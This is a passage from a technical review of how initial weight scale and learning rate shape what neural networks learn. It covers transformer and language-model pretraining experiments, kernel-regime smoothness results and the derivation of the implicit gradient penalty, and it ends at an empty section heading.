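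The most direct tests on transformers, the networks behind current language models, come from a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. A transformer represents each token in a sequence (a word, piece of a word or number) by a trained vector, its embedding. Attention layers then move information between positions. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) mapped how the initial scale determines whether a transformer infers a rule for combining operations or memorizes the answers. In *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization*, Yao, Zhang and Xu (2025) then trained transformers on reasoning and memorization tasks at the same time.

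Each of their sequences contained nine numbers, of which only three adjacent ones mattered: a key between 21 and 120, followed by two smaller numbers. If the smaller numbers were between 11 and 20, the answer was the sum of all three, so 50, 12, 15 gave 77. If they were between 1 and 10, the answer was a random number, fixed for each combination, which the network could only memorize. The researchers never showed the network 11 and 13 together in training, then tested it on sums containing that pair.

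The initial weights had standard deviation d^(−γ), where d is a dimension of the weight matrix, so a larger γ means smaller weights. The usual choice is γ = 0.5. For d = 200, the embedding dimension here, the standard deviation is 0.20 at γ = 0.3, 0.07 at γ = 0.5 and 0.014 at γ = 0.8. The models had two layers and were trained on 200,000 sequences for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data).

At γ = 0.3, the network was memorizing everything. The loss fell at almost the same rate on the training sums and the random answers, but hardly moved on the held-out sums. At γ = 0.8, the loss fell much faster on the training sums than on the random answers, and it also fell on the held-out sums.

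Yao and colleagues attribute this to how embeddings begin to grow. When all weights are tiny, the network gives every answer the same probability, whatever the input. The gradient on a token's embedding then depends only on how often each answer accompanies that token. For the numbers 1 to 10, the answers are random, so all ten embeddings get the same gradient and stay nearly parallel. The network therefore has trouble telling them apart and learns their combinations slowly. For the numbers 11 to 20, the answers that accompany 15 are on average one higher than those that accompany 14. Their embeddings soon spread out in numerical order, which helps the network learn addition.

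Yao and colleagues also built a second memorization task, in which each random answer came from a range that depended on the key and the two smaller numbers. The task still had no rule to find, but the network learned it much faster than the first. This suggests that small initial weights favour tokens whose typical answers differ, rather than reasoning in general. A task that needs reasoning may or may not have such tokens.

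The group also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on a mixture of logic exercises and children's stories. The loss fell faster on the exercises, and the embeddings of their tokens were less similar to one another (average cosine similarity 0.12, against 0.53 for the stories). This run used only γ = 0.8, so we can't tell from it whether the initial scale caused the difference. Formulaic exercises may just be easier to predict than stories.

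### Small initial weights in language-model pretraining

The group next turned to pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Hang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs*, reported average gains over 15 benchmarks of 4.6 points for a model with 0.9 billion parameters and 3.4 points for one with 2.4 billion. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, scores rose from 21.8 to 40.2 for the smaller model and from 52.8 to 63.8 for the larger. But the researchers also raised weight decay tenfold when they shrank the initial weights, so the gains cannot be credited to initialization alone. In smaller models with the stronger weight decay, the weights ended at similar sizes whatever γ was. For the 2.4-billion-parameter model, the researchers raised γ only from 0.5 to 0.58, because smaller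 initial weights caused sudden spikes in the loss.

In June 2026 the group published a more direct test. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared γ = 0.5 with γ = 1 in models of about 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 billion parameters. For a weight matrix with 2,048 inputs, raising γ from 0.5 to 1 reduces the standard deviation of the initial weights from 0.022 to 0.0005, a factor of 45. Each model trained for one epoch on 36 billion tokens of Chinese and English web pages, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code.

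The smaller weights gave a lower validation loss at every model size, but the gain shrank from about 0.05 in the smallest model to 0.003 in the largest. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct token, so these gains correspond to raising that probability by about 5% and 0.3%. Hang and colleagues attributed the shrinking gain to two components of the standard transformer, although from these figures alone the effect seems to disappear in large models.

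The first is RMSNorm, a normalization step that divides a hidden vector by the root mean square of its entries. To prevent division by zero, it includes a small constant ε:

RMSNorm(h) = h / √(mean of hᵢ² + ε).

Trained gain factors then multiply the normalized entries. With γ = 1 and 2,048 entries per vector, the mean square of an initial embedding is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, far below the usual ε of 10⁻⁵, so the normalized entries are about 0.15 instead of about 1. In the smallest model, whose vectors have 768 entries, the same calculation gives 0.38, so ε shrinks the entries more in wider models. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹² reduced the largest model's loss by about 0.038 at γ = 1 but by only 0.001 at γ = 0.5.

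The second component is attention. Language models often place a large share of their attention on the first token, whatever that token is, a pattern called an attention sink. In the largest model, that share was about 0.11 higher at γ = 1 than at γ = 0.5. Hang and colleagues added gated attention, which multiplies the output of each attention head by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. The gate shrank the sink and, with ε already lowered, reduced the loss by about 0.047 at γ = 1 and 0.004 at γ = 0.5.

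Adding up these figures gives a gap of about 0.08 between the two initial scales in the largest model, where there had been 0.003. Across sizes, Hang and colleagues estimated that small initial weights were worth about 79% more parameters. They found the same pattern in two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. With both changes in place, the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored as follows (in percent):

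| Benchmark | Content | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C | science questions | 27.28 | 29.01 | 1.73 |
| TriviaQA | trivia | 8.80 | 13.00 | 4.20 |
| MMLU | exam questions | 25.32 | 27.11 | 1.79 |
| HellaSwag | choice of text endings | 38.74 | 43.38 | 4.64 |
| BBH | mixed reasoning tasks | 28.18 | 29.50 | 1.32 |
| SocialIQA | social situations | 40.17 | 40.22 | 0.05 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 2.70 | 7.60 | 4.90 |
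| MATH500 | harder mathematics | 6.00 | 10.00 | 4.00 |
| Average | | 22.15 | 24.98 | 2.83 |

(The paper prints the first average as 22.47, which does not match its rows.) Every score rises, but many remain low. MMLU offers four choices per question, so guessing would score about 25%. The gain on MATH500 is 20 more problems out of 500. Trivia scores rose about as much as mathematics scores, which does not fit well with the idea of a special benefit for reasoning.

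### Why γ = 1 is the best value

Still smaller weights made the loss worse. Hang and colleagues explain the optimum by the structure of a transformer, in which each layer adds an update to a running vector that begins as the token's embedding. Let d be the length of that vector. An embedding with entries of size d^(−γ) has norm about d^(1/2−γ). RMSNorm rescales it to norm d^(1/2), provided that ε is negligible. Each random weight matrix then multiplies the norm by about d^(1/2−γ). An update that passes through two such matrices has norm d^(3/2−2γ), and its ratio to the embedding is

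d^(3/2−2γ) / d^(1/2−γ) = d^(1−γ).

With d = 2,048, the updates start out 45 times as large as the embedding at γ = 0.5 and about equal to it at γ = 1. At γ = 1.25 they start out 15% as large, so the network is initially close to passing its input through unchanged, and its layers contribute little early in training. The measured ratios followed this formula, which omits constant factors such as the number of layers.

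By the same argument, γ differs from the α of the solvable models. Shrinking all the weights of a homogeneous network together scales its output without changing the relative sizes of the output's parts. In a transformer, doing so makes the embedding larger relative to the updates, because the updates pass through weight matrices after normalization and the embedding does not.

Such shifts alone can matter a good deal. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), the embeddings of a 400-million-parameter model originally started with a standard deviation of 1. Changing only that initial scale improved perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 9.0%, or roughly 0.09 in loss, which is about as large as the gap between γ = 0.5 and γ = 1 after both repairs.

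### Condensation

Hang and colleagues attribute the benefit of small weights to condensation, in which the rows of a weight matrix first align along a few directions and later spread out again. They tracked it using the cosine similarity between rows and the stable rank of the matrix. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them. It is 1 when the rows are all parallel and equals the size of the matrix when the singular values are all equal.

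Both kinds of model started with a high stable rank because their weights were random. At γ = 1 the stable rank dropped steeply and then climbed, while blocks of aligned rows appeared and gradually faded. At γ = 0.5 it declined slowly and no blocks formed. The γ = 1 pattern resembles the ReLU networks of Town and colleagues, in which tiny hidden units first turn towards shared directions and later fit the remaining examples. Hang and colleagues infer that training first moves the model towards the fewest rules that explain the data, then adds more complex ones.

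Part of the contrast may be arithmetic, however. A trained matrix is the sum of its initial value and the changes made in training. If the early changes have low rank, they quickly dominate a tiny initial matrix, but a large random one can obscure them. The stable rank of the whole matrix would then differ between the two models even if training had changed both in the same way. Measuring the stable rank of the changes alone would settle whether this explains the contrast.

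The researchers also compared predictions on 4 billion validation tokens. Predictions for most tokens changed little or got slightly worse, and the gain came from a minority of moderately to highly difficult tokens. In a short derivation about a quadratic function, for example, the model with small initial weights gave higher probability to the tokens for the slope and the critical point. This fits a preference for rules, but almost any improvement would probably show a similar pattern, because easy tokens leave little room for improvement and the hardest are mostly noise that no model can predict. The right comparison would be a standard model trained longer to reach the same loss.

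### Regularization or easier optimization

The 2026 results show that small initial weights can help pretraining, but they do not show implicit regularization, meaning a preference among solutions that fit the data equally well. Each dense model trained on its 36 billion tokens once, which for the largest is about 24 tokens per parameter, and never came close to fitting them all exactly. Every batch in a single epoch is new, so the training loss also measures performance on unseen text. A lower loss after a fixed number of tokens may just mean that training went faster.

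Several of the findings suggest this. The repairs to RMSNorm and attention improve how signals travel through the network, and the argument for γ = 1 is that it keeps every layer active early in training. Still, the two explanations overlap. A model that learns simple rules first could need less text to reach a given loss, so its bias toward simple rules would show up as faster training.

The learning rate complicates the comparison further. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026), Liu, Zheng and colleagues at Peking University and Ant Group found that the loss depends mostly on the effective learning rate, which is the learning rate divided by the norm of the weights. When they matched this ratio at every step, runs with very different learning rates and norms had almost the same loss throughout, usually within a few thousandths. They did not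 vary the initial scale, but their result suggests that starting with smaller weights acts at first like raising the learning rate. At the same learning rate, weights that start 45 times smaller have an initial effective learning rate 45 times higher.

Hang and colleagues used the AdamW optimizer, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. At the largest model's peak rate of 0.0002, a weight that keeps moving in one direction moves by its typical initial size in two or three steps at γ = 1, and in about 110 steps at γ = 0.5. They list one peak learning rate for each model size. Without a separate search for the best rate at each γ, part of the advantage of small initial weights could come from a learning rate that suits them better.

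The gain of 0.003 is hard to distinguish from random variation, and Hang and colleagues report no repeated runs with different seeds. In a 124-million-parameter model, Liu and colleagues found that changing only the random seed for the initial weights shifted the loss by about 0.011 on average, and changing the order of the data shifted it by 0.016. The gains of 0.05 and 0.08 are well above these shifts, though the shifts were measured on a different model and dataset.

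A cleaner test would train both kinds of model for many epochs on a small corpus, tuning the learning rate for each, until they fit the corpus equally well. Any remaining difference on new text would be due to implicit regularization.

As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of the 2026 study, which comes from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, MemTensor and the Institute for Advanced Algorithms Research. Its corresponding author, Zhi-Qin John Xu, also co-wrote the 2024 and 2025 transformer papers, so all of this evidence depends on one group. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the closest work from outside the group, is less encouraging, though it did not test γ = 1. It compared several schemes for setting the size of each component's weights in a 24-layer model. Using a realistic overall scale narrowed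 the schemes' disadvantage, but they still did not consistently beat the standard initialization. Training also partly overwrote the imposed pattern of weight sizes. Larger projects have kept the usual scale. For example, *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), which describes pretraining on 3 trillion tokens, used a standard deviation of d^(−1/2) (γ = 0.5) for its embeddings and output layer.

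## Why larger initial weights can give smoother solutions

The case for large initial weights starts from the kernel regime, in which training leads a network to the function closest to its initial one among those that fit the training data. *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) measures this distance as ‖f − f₀‖_K, where f₀ is the network's function before training and f is its function after training.

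The subscript K stands for the tangent kernel, which sets how this distance counts different kinds of change. If a function g is a sum of the kernel's eigenfunctions with coefficients aᵢ, and λᵢ are the eigenvalues, then

‖g‖²_K = Σ aᵢ²/λᵢ.

A component with a small eigenvalue is therefore expensive. In the kernels of common networks, rapidly oscillating components usually have small eigenvalues. A network that starts at f₀ = 0 thus ends at a function that fits the data with little unnecessary oscillation, and in this sense a larger scale can regularize more. (Large weights can also lead to flatter minima when the learning rate is finite, which is a separate effect.)

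### Sharing the bend among many units

A two-layer ReLU network with a single input x computes a continuous piecewise linear function. A hidden unit with input weight w, bias b and output weight v adds one breakpoint at x = −b/w, where the slope changes by |wv| in magnitude. In *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines*, Sahs, Pyle and colleagues (2020) tracked these breakpoints and slope changes, rather than the weights, during training.

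Multiplying w and b by α and dividing v by α leaves the function unchanged, but initially makes the breakpoints move about α² times more slowly and the slope changes grow about α² times faster. Here α controls the relative scale of the layers, which Azulay and colleagues found can produce the kernel regime by itself in linear networks. For their theorem, Sahs and colleagues initialize the output weights at zero, so the function starts flat, and enlarge only the first layer. As α grows, the breakpoints stop moving, and training amounts to linear regression on the slope changes μᵢ, which finds the fit with the smallest Σμᵢ².

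Suppose that the slope has to rise by 1 between two training points. The sum of squares is 1 if one unit makes the whole change, but 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 if ten units contribute 0.1 each. Minimizing the sum therefore spreads the change over many units, which produces a gentle curve instead of a corner. The same spreading hurts the ℓ2 solution when the true coefficients are sparse.

For a very wide network with evenly spaced breakpoints, minimizing the sum becomes minimizing ∫f″(x)² dx, the total squared curvature. The solution is the natural cubic spline, a standard smooth curve through data points. In *How (Implicit) Regularization of ReLU Neural Networks Characterizes the Learned Function*, Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte (2019) proved a similar result for wide networks with a random, untrained first layer. In *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, Williams, Trager and colleagues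 (2019) also covered unevenly spaced breakpoints. Curvature is then penalized less where the initial breakpoints are dense, so the initialization also affects where the curve bends.

At smaller α the breakpoints move and gather at the training points, which gives nearly straight lines from one point to the next. Sahs and colleagues trained networks with evenly distributed breakpoints and a flat start on random data, then measured the average absolute distance of the trained function from each kind of curve:

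| α | Distance from straight-line interpolation | Distance from cubic spline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.251 | 0.326 |
| 1 | 0.137 | 0.199 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.117 |
| 10 | 0.122 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.159 | 0.030 |

At α = 3 the network nearly joins the training points with straight lines, and from α = 10 it is close to the cubic spline. At the smallest scales it resembles neither, because the breakpoints gather at only some of the training points. With a standard random initialization, which crowds the breakpoints around zero and does not start flat, the straight-line stage disappears and the network matches the cubic spline less closely (0.056 at α = 100).

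Connected straight lines and a cubic spline can both interpolate the training points. The spline predicts better if the data come from a smooth curve, but it tends to overshoot near corners if the true function has them.

### Random targets on a sphere

Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022), in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, worked out when smoothness helps in higher dimensions. Their inputs are n random points on the unit sphere in d dimensions. The target is a random function with no preferred direction, whose smoothness ν is roughly the number of derivatives it has. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units without biases.

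They compared two extremes. One is regression with the exact tangent kernel of an infinitely wide network. The other is feature learning that ends at the interpolating solution with the smallest sum of absolute output weights, when each unit's input weights have length 1. This solution is sparse, since it needs at most n distinct units however wide the network is. The squared test error falls as n^(−β), with

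β = min(2d, 2ν)/(d − 1) for the tangent kernel,

β = min(d + 2, 2ν)/(d − 1) for sparse feature learning.

For a very smooth target, the first term in each minimum applies. In three dimensions, β is 6/2 = 3 for the tangent kernel and 5/2 = 2.5 for feature learning, so ten times as much data reduces the error by a factor of 1,000 with the tangent kernel and about 316 with feature learning. In five dimensions, β is 10/4 = 2.5 for the tangent kernel and 7/4 = 1.75 for feature learning, and the factors are about 316 and 56, respectively.

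| d | β, tangent kernel | β, feature learning | Kernel has the larger β if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | never |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | ν > 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.75 | ν > 3.5 |
| very large | about 2 | about 1 | ν > (d + 2)/2 |

The last column matters as much as the exponents. In five dimensions, a target with ν = 3 gives β = 6/4 = 1.5 for both methods. The smoothness needed for the kernel to outperform feature learning grows with the dimension, and at d = 1,000 the target would need about 500 derivatives. Feature learning never outperforms the kernel in these formulas because the target depends equally on every direction, so there are no special directions to learn.

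The exponents come from comparing how rough the building blocks are. Spherical harmonics are the equivalent on a sphere of sine waves on a circle, and there are about k^(d−2) of them at frequency k. With n examples, a network can determine about n of these components, those with frequencies up to about n^(1/(d−1)). Above that cutoff, the network's components are unrelated to the target's, and if the target is smooth, these high-frequency components of the network make up most of the error.

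In three dimensions the cutoff is √n. The tangent kernel's components shrink as k⁻³, and those of a single ReLU unit as k^(−2.5). To get the error, one squares these, multiplies by the k harmonics at each frequency, and adds up everything above the cutoff:

- For the kernel, the sum of k · k⁻⁶ above √n is of order (√n)⁻⁴ = n⁻².
- For feature learning, the sum of k · k⁻⁵ above √n is of order (√n)⁻³ = n^(−1.5).

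The squared coefficients of the building blocks add up to about 1/n, and multiplying by this remaining factor gives n⁻³ and n^(−2.5). The kernel solution is smoother because each of its building blocks averages over many ReLU units, whose creases point in different directions, while a sparse solution keeps the creases of a few units.

Training only the output weights gives an even smoother kernel. Its exponent for very smooth targets is (2d + 4)/(d − 1), which is 5 in three dimensions and 8 on a circle. The value of 8 is the classical rate for cubic splines, though the text of the paper gives 6, apparently by mistake. The full tangent kernel leaves a kink at every training point on the circle, so whether the solution resembles a cubic spline depends on which layer does most of the learning.

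This derivation is partly heuristic, but the numerical tests agreed with it. One test used the constant function f(x) = 1 in two, three and five dimensions. Reproducing even this simple function exactly with ReLU units that have no bias takes a continuous spread of units in all directions. No finite set is enough, because each unit is zero on half of the sphere and creased at the edge of that half. Sparsity is therefore a poor notion of simplicity for this target and architecture.

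Most of the feature-learning tests used a small explicit penalty on the output weights, which is not implicit regularization. So Petrini and colleagues also trained networks without a penalty, using a very small output multiplier, which has the same effect as small initial weights. These networks did not reach the solution with the smallest weights, but they were still sparse, with a number of distinct units proportional to n, and their errors fell at the predicted rates.

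### Fully connected networks on images

Petrini and colleagues found the same ordering on the image sets MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. Classifiers based on the exact tangent kernel of an infinitely wide fully connected network made fewer test errors than feature-learning networks of width 1,000. The researchers averaged the feature-learning networks' predictions over several random initializations.

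Their explanation is that a slight deformation of a picture, which shifts each pixel by about one position, almost never changes what the picture shows. A good classifier should therefore change little under such deformations. They measured this with the relative sensitivity

R = (average of ‖f(τx) − f(x)‖²) / (average of ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²),

where τ is a random small deformation and η is random noise that changes the image by the same amount on average. A low R means that the classifier is smoother along deformations than along arbitrary directions. R was consistently lower for the kernel on all three datasets, at every training-set size they tried.

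Feature learning also had an advantage on Fashion-MNIST, where the networks that learned features were less sensitive to noise in the border pixels, which carry little information about the class. The kernel still classified better, so Petrini and colleagues conclude that ignoring the border matters less than smoothness. But the evidence is a correlation. They did not test the explanation directly by making a feature-learning network smoother along deformations while holding everything else fixed.

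Geiger, Spigler and colleagues, an overlapping group, had found a similar pattern in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019), where they trained networks on 10,000 images sorted into two classes. Fully connected networks did better in the kernel regime on four image datasets. But a fully connected network did better with feature learning when the MNIST images were reduced to the ten directions in which they vary most. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, also did better with feature learning on CIFAR-10.

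### When the order reverses

The sphere result depends on a target that varies in every direction. In *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020), Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues studied targets that depend on only a few directions of the input. A network that learns features can find those directions, whereas the tangent kernel of a fully connected network treats all directions alike. The kernel does less badly if the inputs vary mostly along those few directions. Their theory predicts that adding noise to the other directions worsens the kernel's performance.

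Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, compared networks with their own tangent kernels on two kinds of artificial target. Multi-index functions depend on a few combinations of the inputs, and staircase functions build up products one input at a time, as in x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. With more than about 1,000 training examples, the networks' errors were orders of magnitude smaller than the kernels'. But on CIFAR-10, a wide ResNet and its kernel performed about equally well up to roughly 10,000 examples.

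The smoothness argument is harder to apply to convolutional networks. Chizat and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues both found that these networks do worse in the kernel regime, even though their structure builds in some tolerance of small shifts, which might be expected to reduce their need for feature learning. Petrini and colleagues point out that many of the best image networks are not stable under deformations at the start and become so during training. Feature learning thus makes these networks smoother along deformations, while it makes fully connected networks less smooth. Petrini and colleagues had no explanation for this difference, so their image results support large initial weights only for fully connected networks.

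### The random function that remains

So far the kernel solution has started from zero. For an ordinary network, which starts from a random function f₀, Zhang and colleagues showed that the final function in the kernel regime is exactly

f = f_zero + (f₀ − f̂₀).

Here f_zero is the solution from a zero start, and f̂₀ is what the same kernel would learn if the training targets were the values of f₀. The term in brackets is zero at every training input but generally not elsewhere, and it consists mainly of the rapid oscillations of f₀. If f₀ is random with mean zero, the expected squared test error is the squared error of f_zero plus the average square of the bracketed term, so a random start can only add to the expected error.

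In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, making all the initial weights ten times larger multiplies both f₀ and the kernel by 100. Scaling the kernel by a constant does not change the function it fits. So once the network is in the kernel regime, f_zero stays the same, while the leftover grows 100-fold and the squared error it adds grows 10,000-fold. This added error soon outweighs any benefit from smoothness.

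Zhang and colleagues fitted ten points of a sine curve with a wide network whose initial weights were large, and the fitted curve fluctuated between the points. Centring the network's initial output at zero made the curve much flatter. On a Boston house-price dataset, with 400 training and 106 test examples, centring greatly reduced the test error. Centring also sped up learning and improved accuracy on MNIST in a network outside the kernel regime.

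More data shrinks the leftover, but slowly. Chen, Li and Lin (2024), in *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, analysed very wide networks at the standard initial scale, trained on noisy data. Even with a very smooth target and training stopped at the best time, the error falls no faster than n^(−3/(d+3)) for n samples in d input dimensions. Halving the error therefore takes at least about six times as much data in five dimensions and about 20 billion times as much in 100. Centring the network removes this limit.

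In one dimension, the starting function can reverse the effect of scale. When Sahs and colleagues varied the variance of the initial weights without making the starting function flat, larger weights gave rougher functions in the gaps between training points. A deliberately spiky starting function fitted the training data about as well as a standard one but predicted much worse. Larger weights give smoother solutions only when the starting function is flat or centred. Petrini and colleagues met this condition in their image tests by computing the kernel solution directly, without a random starting function, so merely enlarging the weights of an ordinary network would not reproduce their results.

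### How much the features change and how useful they are

If feature learning can help or hurt, the amount of it should predict test performance poorly. Göring and colleagues tested this by distinguishing the strength of feature learning from the quality of the features. They measured strength by how much the tangent kernel changes during training, and quality by how far the network's test error falls below that of its initial kernel.

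They then trained networks on correct labels and on randomly shuffled ones, which leave no rule to learn. In a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the kernel changed about as much in both cases. In a fully connected network on staircase functions, it changed more with correct labels once there were about 3,000 examples. That difference vanished when they multiplied the network's output by 100, although the test error hardly changed. A measure based on the last hidden layer also did not distinguish correct labels from shuffled ones.

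These results show that a large change in the features is not evidence that the features are good. They are less informative about initialization scale, because shuffling the labels changes the task, and the question here is how scale matters on a fixed task. Only the test with the multiplier addresses that question, and it compares just two settings. The staircase results show that feature learning can be essential even when its strength predicts little.

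Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, likewise argue that a single range from lazy to rich is too coarse, and propose measuring how easily a network's internal signals for different classes can be told apart. Feature learning also has a drawback when the task changes. In experiments in *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025), networks trained on a series of tasks forgot more of the earlier ones when their features changed more.

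### An optimum between the extremes

In *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, the most direct later test on modern image networks, Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026) found that the scale can be too small as well as too large. They trained a VGG network and three ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, varying an output multiplier c together with the learning rate, and kept only settings in which every run classified more than 99% of the training images correctly. A smaller c strengthens feature learning, as smaller initial weights do.

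In every network, test accuracy peaked at an intermediate multiplier c. In one CIFAR-100 comparison, the best accuracy was 53.57% at the default c = 1 and 59.76% at c = 1/16, and it was lower at even smaller multipliers. Longer training would not have helped the networks with those smaller multipliers, since their test accuracy had already peaked. On generated pictures of dogs, choosing the right multiplier mattered more when the pictures varied in more independent ways.

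This supports a larger scale only within a limited range. Raising c from a very small value improves test accuracy, but the best value in the CIFAR-100 comparison was still 16 times smaller than the default. Some of the decline at large c may also come from the random starting function, which the multiplier enlarges.

Yeom and colleagues explain the optimum without appealing to smoothness, using a two-layer ReLU network that separates two noisy classes. With very small initial weights, the hidden units for a class align almost exactly with the average of its training examples before the loss falls much. That average differs from the true class direction because the sample is finite, so the units' directions include the sampling error. They call this over-alignment. Larger initial weights leave the units spread more widely around the average. This wider range can include the true direction,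 but it also includes worse ones that allow over-fitting.

The theorem gives an upper bound on the error. It assumes that training examples of the same class point in broadly similar directions and that examples of different classes point in broadly opposite directions. Simulations of the model showed the same trade-off. As the number of examples grows relative to the dimension, the average approaches the true direction, and the best initial scale in this model goes to zero. In tests with five-layer convolutional networks, the best multiplier also fell as the training set grew.

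## Why larger learning rates are said to regularize more

Work on the learning rate h is the other source of the claim that a larger scale regularizes more. Gradient flow has no learning rate, so any effect of h on the final solution comes from the finite length of the steps. Researchers have proposed two such effects. Longer steps act like a small penalty on steep regions of the loss, and they prevent training from settling at sharp minima. (The size of the weights affects how steep and how sharply curved the loss is, so the learning rate and the initial scale interact.)

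### A penalty that comes from finite steps

Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, derived the penalty with backward error analysis, a technique from the numerical solution of differential equations. They slightly altered the smooth path of gradient flow to find one that the discrete steps of gradient descent follow more closely.

Let g be the gradient ∇L(w) at the current weights and H the Hessian there. One step of gradient descent leads to

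w − hg.

Gradient flow obeys dw/dt = −∇L(w). Differentiating again with the chain rule gives d²w/dt² = −H(dw/dt) = Hg. By Taylor expansion, gradient flow after time h is therefore at

w − hg + (h²/2)Hg + terms of order h³.

A gradient descent step differs from gradient flow by (h²/2)Hg because gradient flow follows the gradient as it changes, while the step keeps its initial direction.

Now add an unknown correction c to the flow, so that dw/dt = −∇L(w) + h·c(w). Over time h, the correction shifts the endpoint by h²c, plus terms of order h³. The corrected flow ends at

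w − hg + h²(c + ½Hg) + terms of order h³,

which matches the gradient descent step up to order h² if c = −½Hg. Since the gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2Hg, this correction equals −¼∇‖∇L‖², and the corrected flow is

dw/dt = −∇(L + (h/4)‖∇L‖²).

Gradient descent with learning rate h approximately follows gradient flow on the loss plus h/4 times the squared gradient norm. The error per step is of order h³, compared with h² for gradient flow on the loss alone.

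### What the penalty changes

The extra term penalizes large gradients. It is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it does not directly favour one interpolating solution over another, and Barrett and Dherin point out that it does not help training escape from a local minimum. It can affect which solution training reaches only by changing the path taken to get there.

They illustrated this with a model that has two weights, a and b, and predicts abx. Suppose that the only training example has x = 1 and target 2. The loss is L = ½(ab − 2)², its squared gradient norm is 2(a² + b²)L, and the modified loss is

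L·(1 + (h/2)(a² + b²)).

The penalty favours a small a² + b², which at every solution of ab = 2 is also the sharpness. In this model the effect has an exact form. Gradient flow leaves a² − b² unchanged, but each gradient descent step multiplies it by 1 − h²r², where r = ab − 2 is the current error. Starting from a = 3 and b = 0 gives these results:

| Training | Final a² − b² | Final sharpness |
|---|---|---|
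| Gradient flow | 9.00 | 9.85 |
| h = 0.1 | 8.64 | 9.52 |
| h = 0.2 | 6.16 | 7.35 |
| Flattest solution, a = b | 0 | 4.00 |

The larger learning rate finds a flatter solution. But every solution in the table predicts 2x, so the flatter ones predict no better. Flatness can improve predictions only in models where flatter solutions compute different functions from sharper ones.

Barrett and Dherin trained five-layer networks on MNIST, with 50 to 1,600 units per layer and learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5. Among networks that fitted the training images exactly, those with larger learning rates had smaller gradients and higher test accuracy. ResNet-18, a convolutional network, showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10. Because a larger learning rate also changes other things, they then added an explicit gradient penalty to the ResNet's loss, which raised test accuracy by more than 12%. This shows that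 penalizing gradients can help, but not that the implicit penalty is strong enough to do the same, since an explicit penalty can be made much stronger than the one any usable learning rate produces.

### The claim about model size

Barrett and Dherin also conclude that the regularization grows in proportion to the number of parameters, p. They reach this by splitting the penalty into two factors:

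(h/4)‖∇L‖² = (hp/4) · (‖∇L‖²/p).

"Implicit Gradient Regularization" calls hp/4 the regularization rate, where h is the learning rate and p is the number of parameters, and calls the average squared gradient per parameter the regularizer. The modified loss depends only on their product, in which p cancels, so this split doesn't affect it. The paper acknowledges that the split is a choice and defends it by showing that test accuracy on MNIST rose with hp/4. That is weak support, because larger networks may predict better for other reasons. Dividing by p also makes the regularizer smaller in a larger network even if the sum of squared gradients is the same.

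Model size can still affect the penalty by changing the total gradient. For the squared loss, ‖∇L‖² equals (z − y)ᵀK(z − y), where z − y is the vector of prediction errors and K is the tangent kernel. The penalty therefore grows with width if the kernel does, and whether the kernel grows depends on how the other scales change with width.

### The version for random batches

*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021) extended the analysis to SGD. Suppose an epoch has m batches, with losses L₁ to Lₘ and average loss L. Let g_k and H_k be the gradient and Hessian of L_k.

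Each step changes the gradients that later batches produce. To second order, this adds h²H_j g_k to the weights for every pair in which batch k comes before batch j. Over all possible orders of the batches, k precedes j half the time, so the average contribution is

(h²/2)(m²Hg − Σ H_k g_k).

Gradient flow over the same time, mh, already contributes (m²h²/2)Hg. The remaining −(h²/2)Σ H_k g_k equals −(h²/4)∇Σ‖∇L_k‖². Spreading it over the time mh gives the modified loss

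L + (h/4m) Σ‖∇L_k‖² = L + (h/4)‖∇L‖² + (h/4m) Σ‖∇L_k − ∇L‖².

The last term penalizes variation in the gradient between batches. When batches are small compared with the dataset, the term's average size is proportional to the learning rate h divided by the batch size, so halving the batch size has about the same effect on the term as doubling h.

Smith and colleagues tested this by training a small Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs in batches of 32. The learning rate with the best test accuracy, 1/64, was 16 times the one with the best training accuracy. When they added the penalty explicitly, with the coefficient that corresponds to a learning rate of 1/64, a single learning rate gave both the best training accuracy and the best test accuracy. This suggests that large steps had helped because of the penalty. On a larger Wide-ResNet, they replaced each step with 16 smaller steps on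 the same batch, which keeps most of the batch noise but weakens the penalty. The best test accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.8%.

The derivation assumes that the learning rate times the number of batches is small. With 50,000 training images, batches of 32 and a learning rate of 1/64, that product is about 24. Smith and colleagues call the assumption "an extreme approximation", so their experiments agree with the theory more closely than it can guarantee.

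### Where the expansion fails

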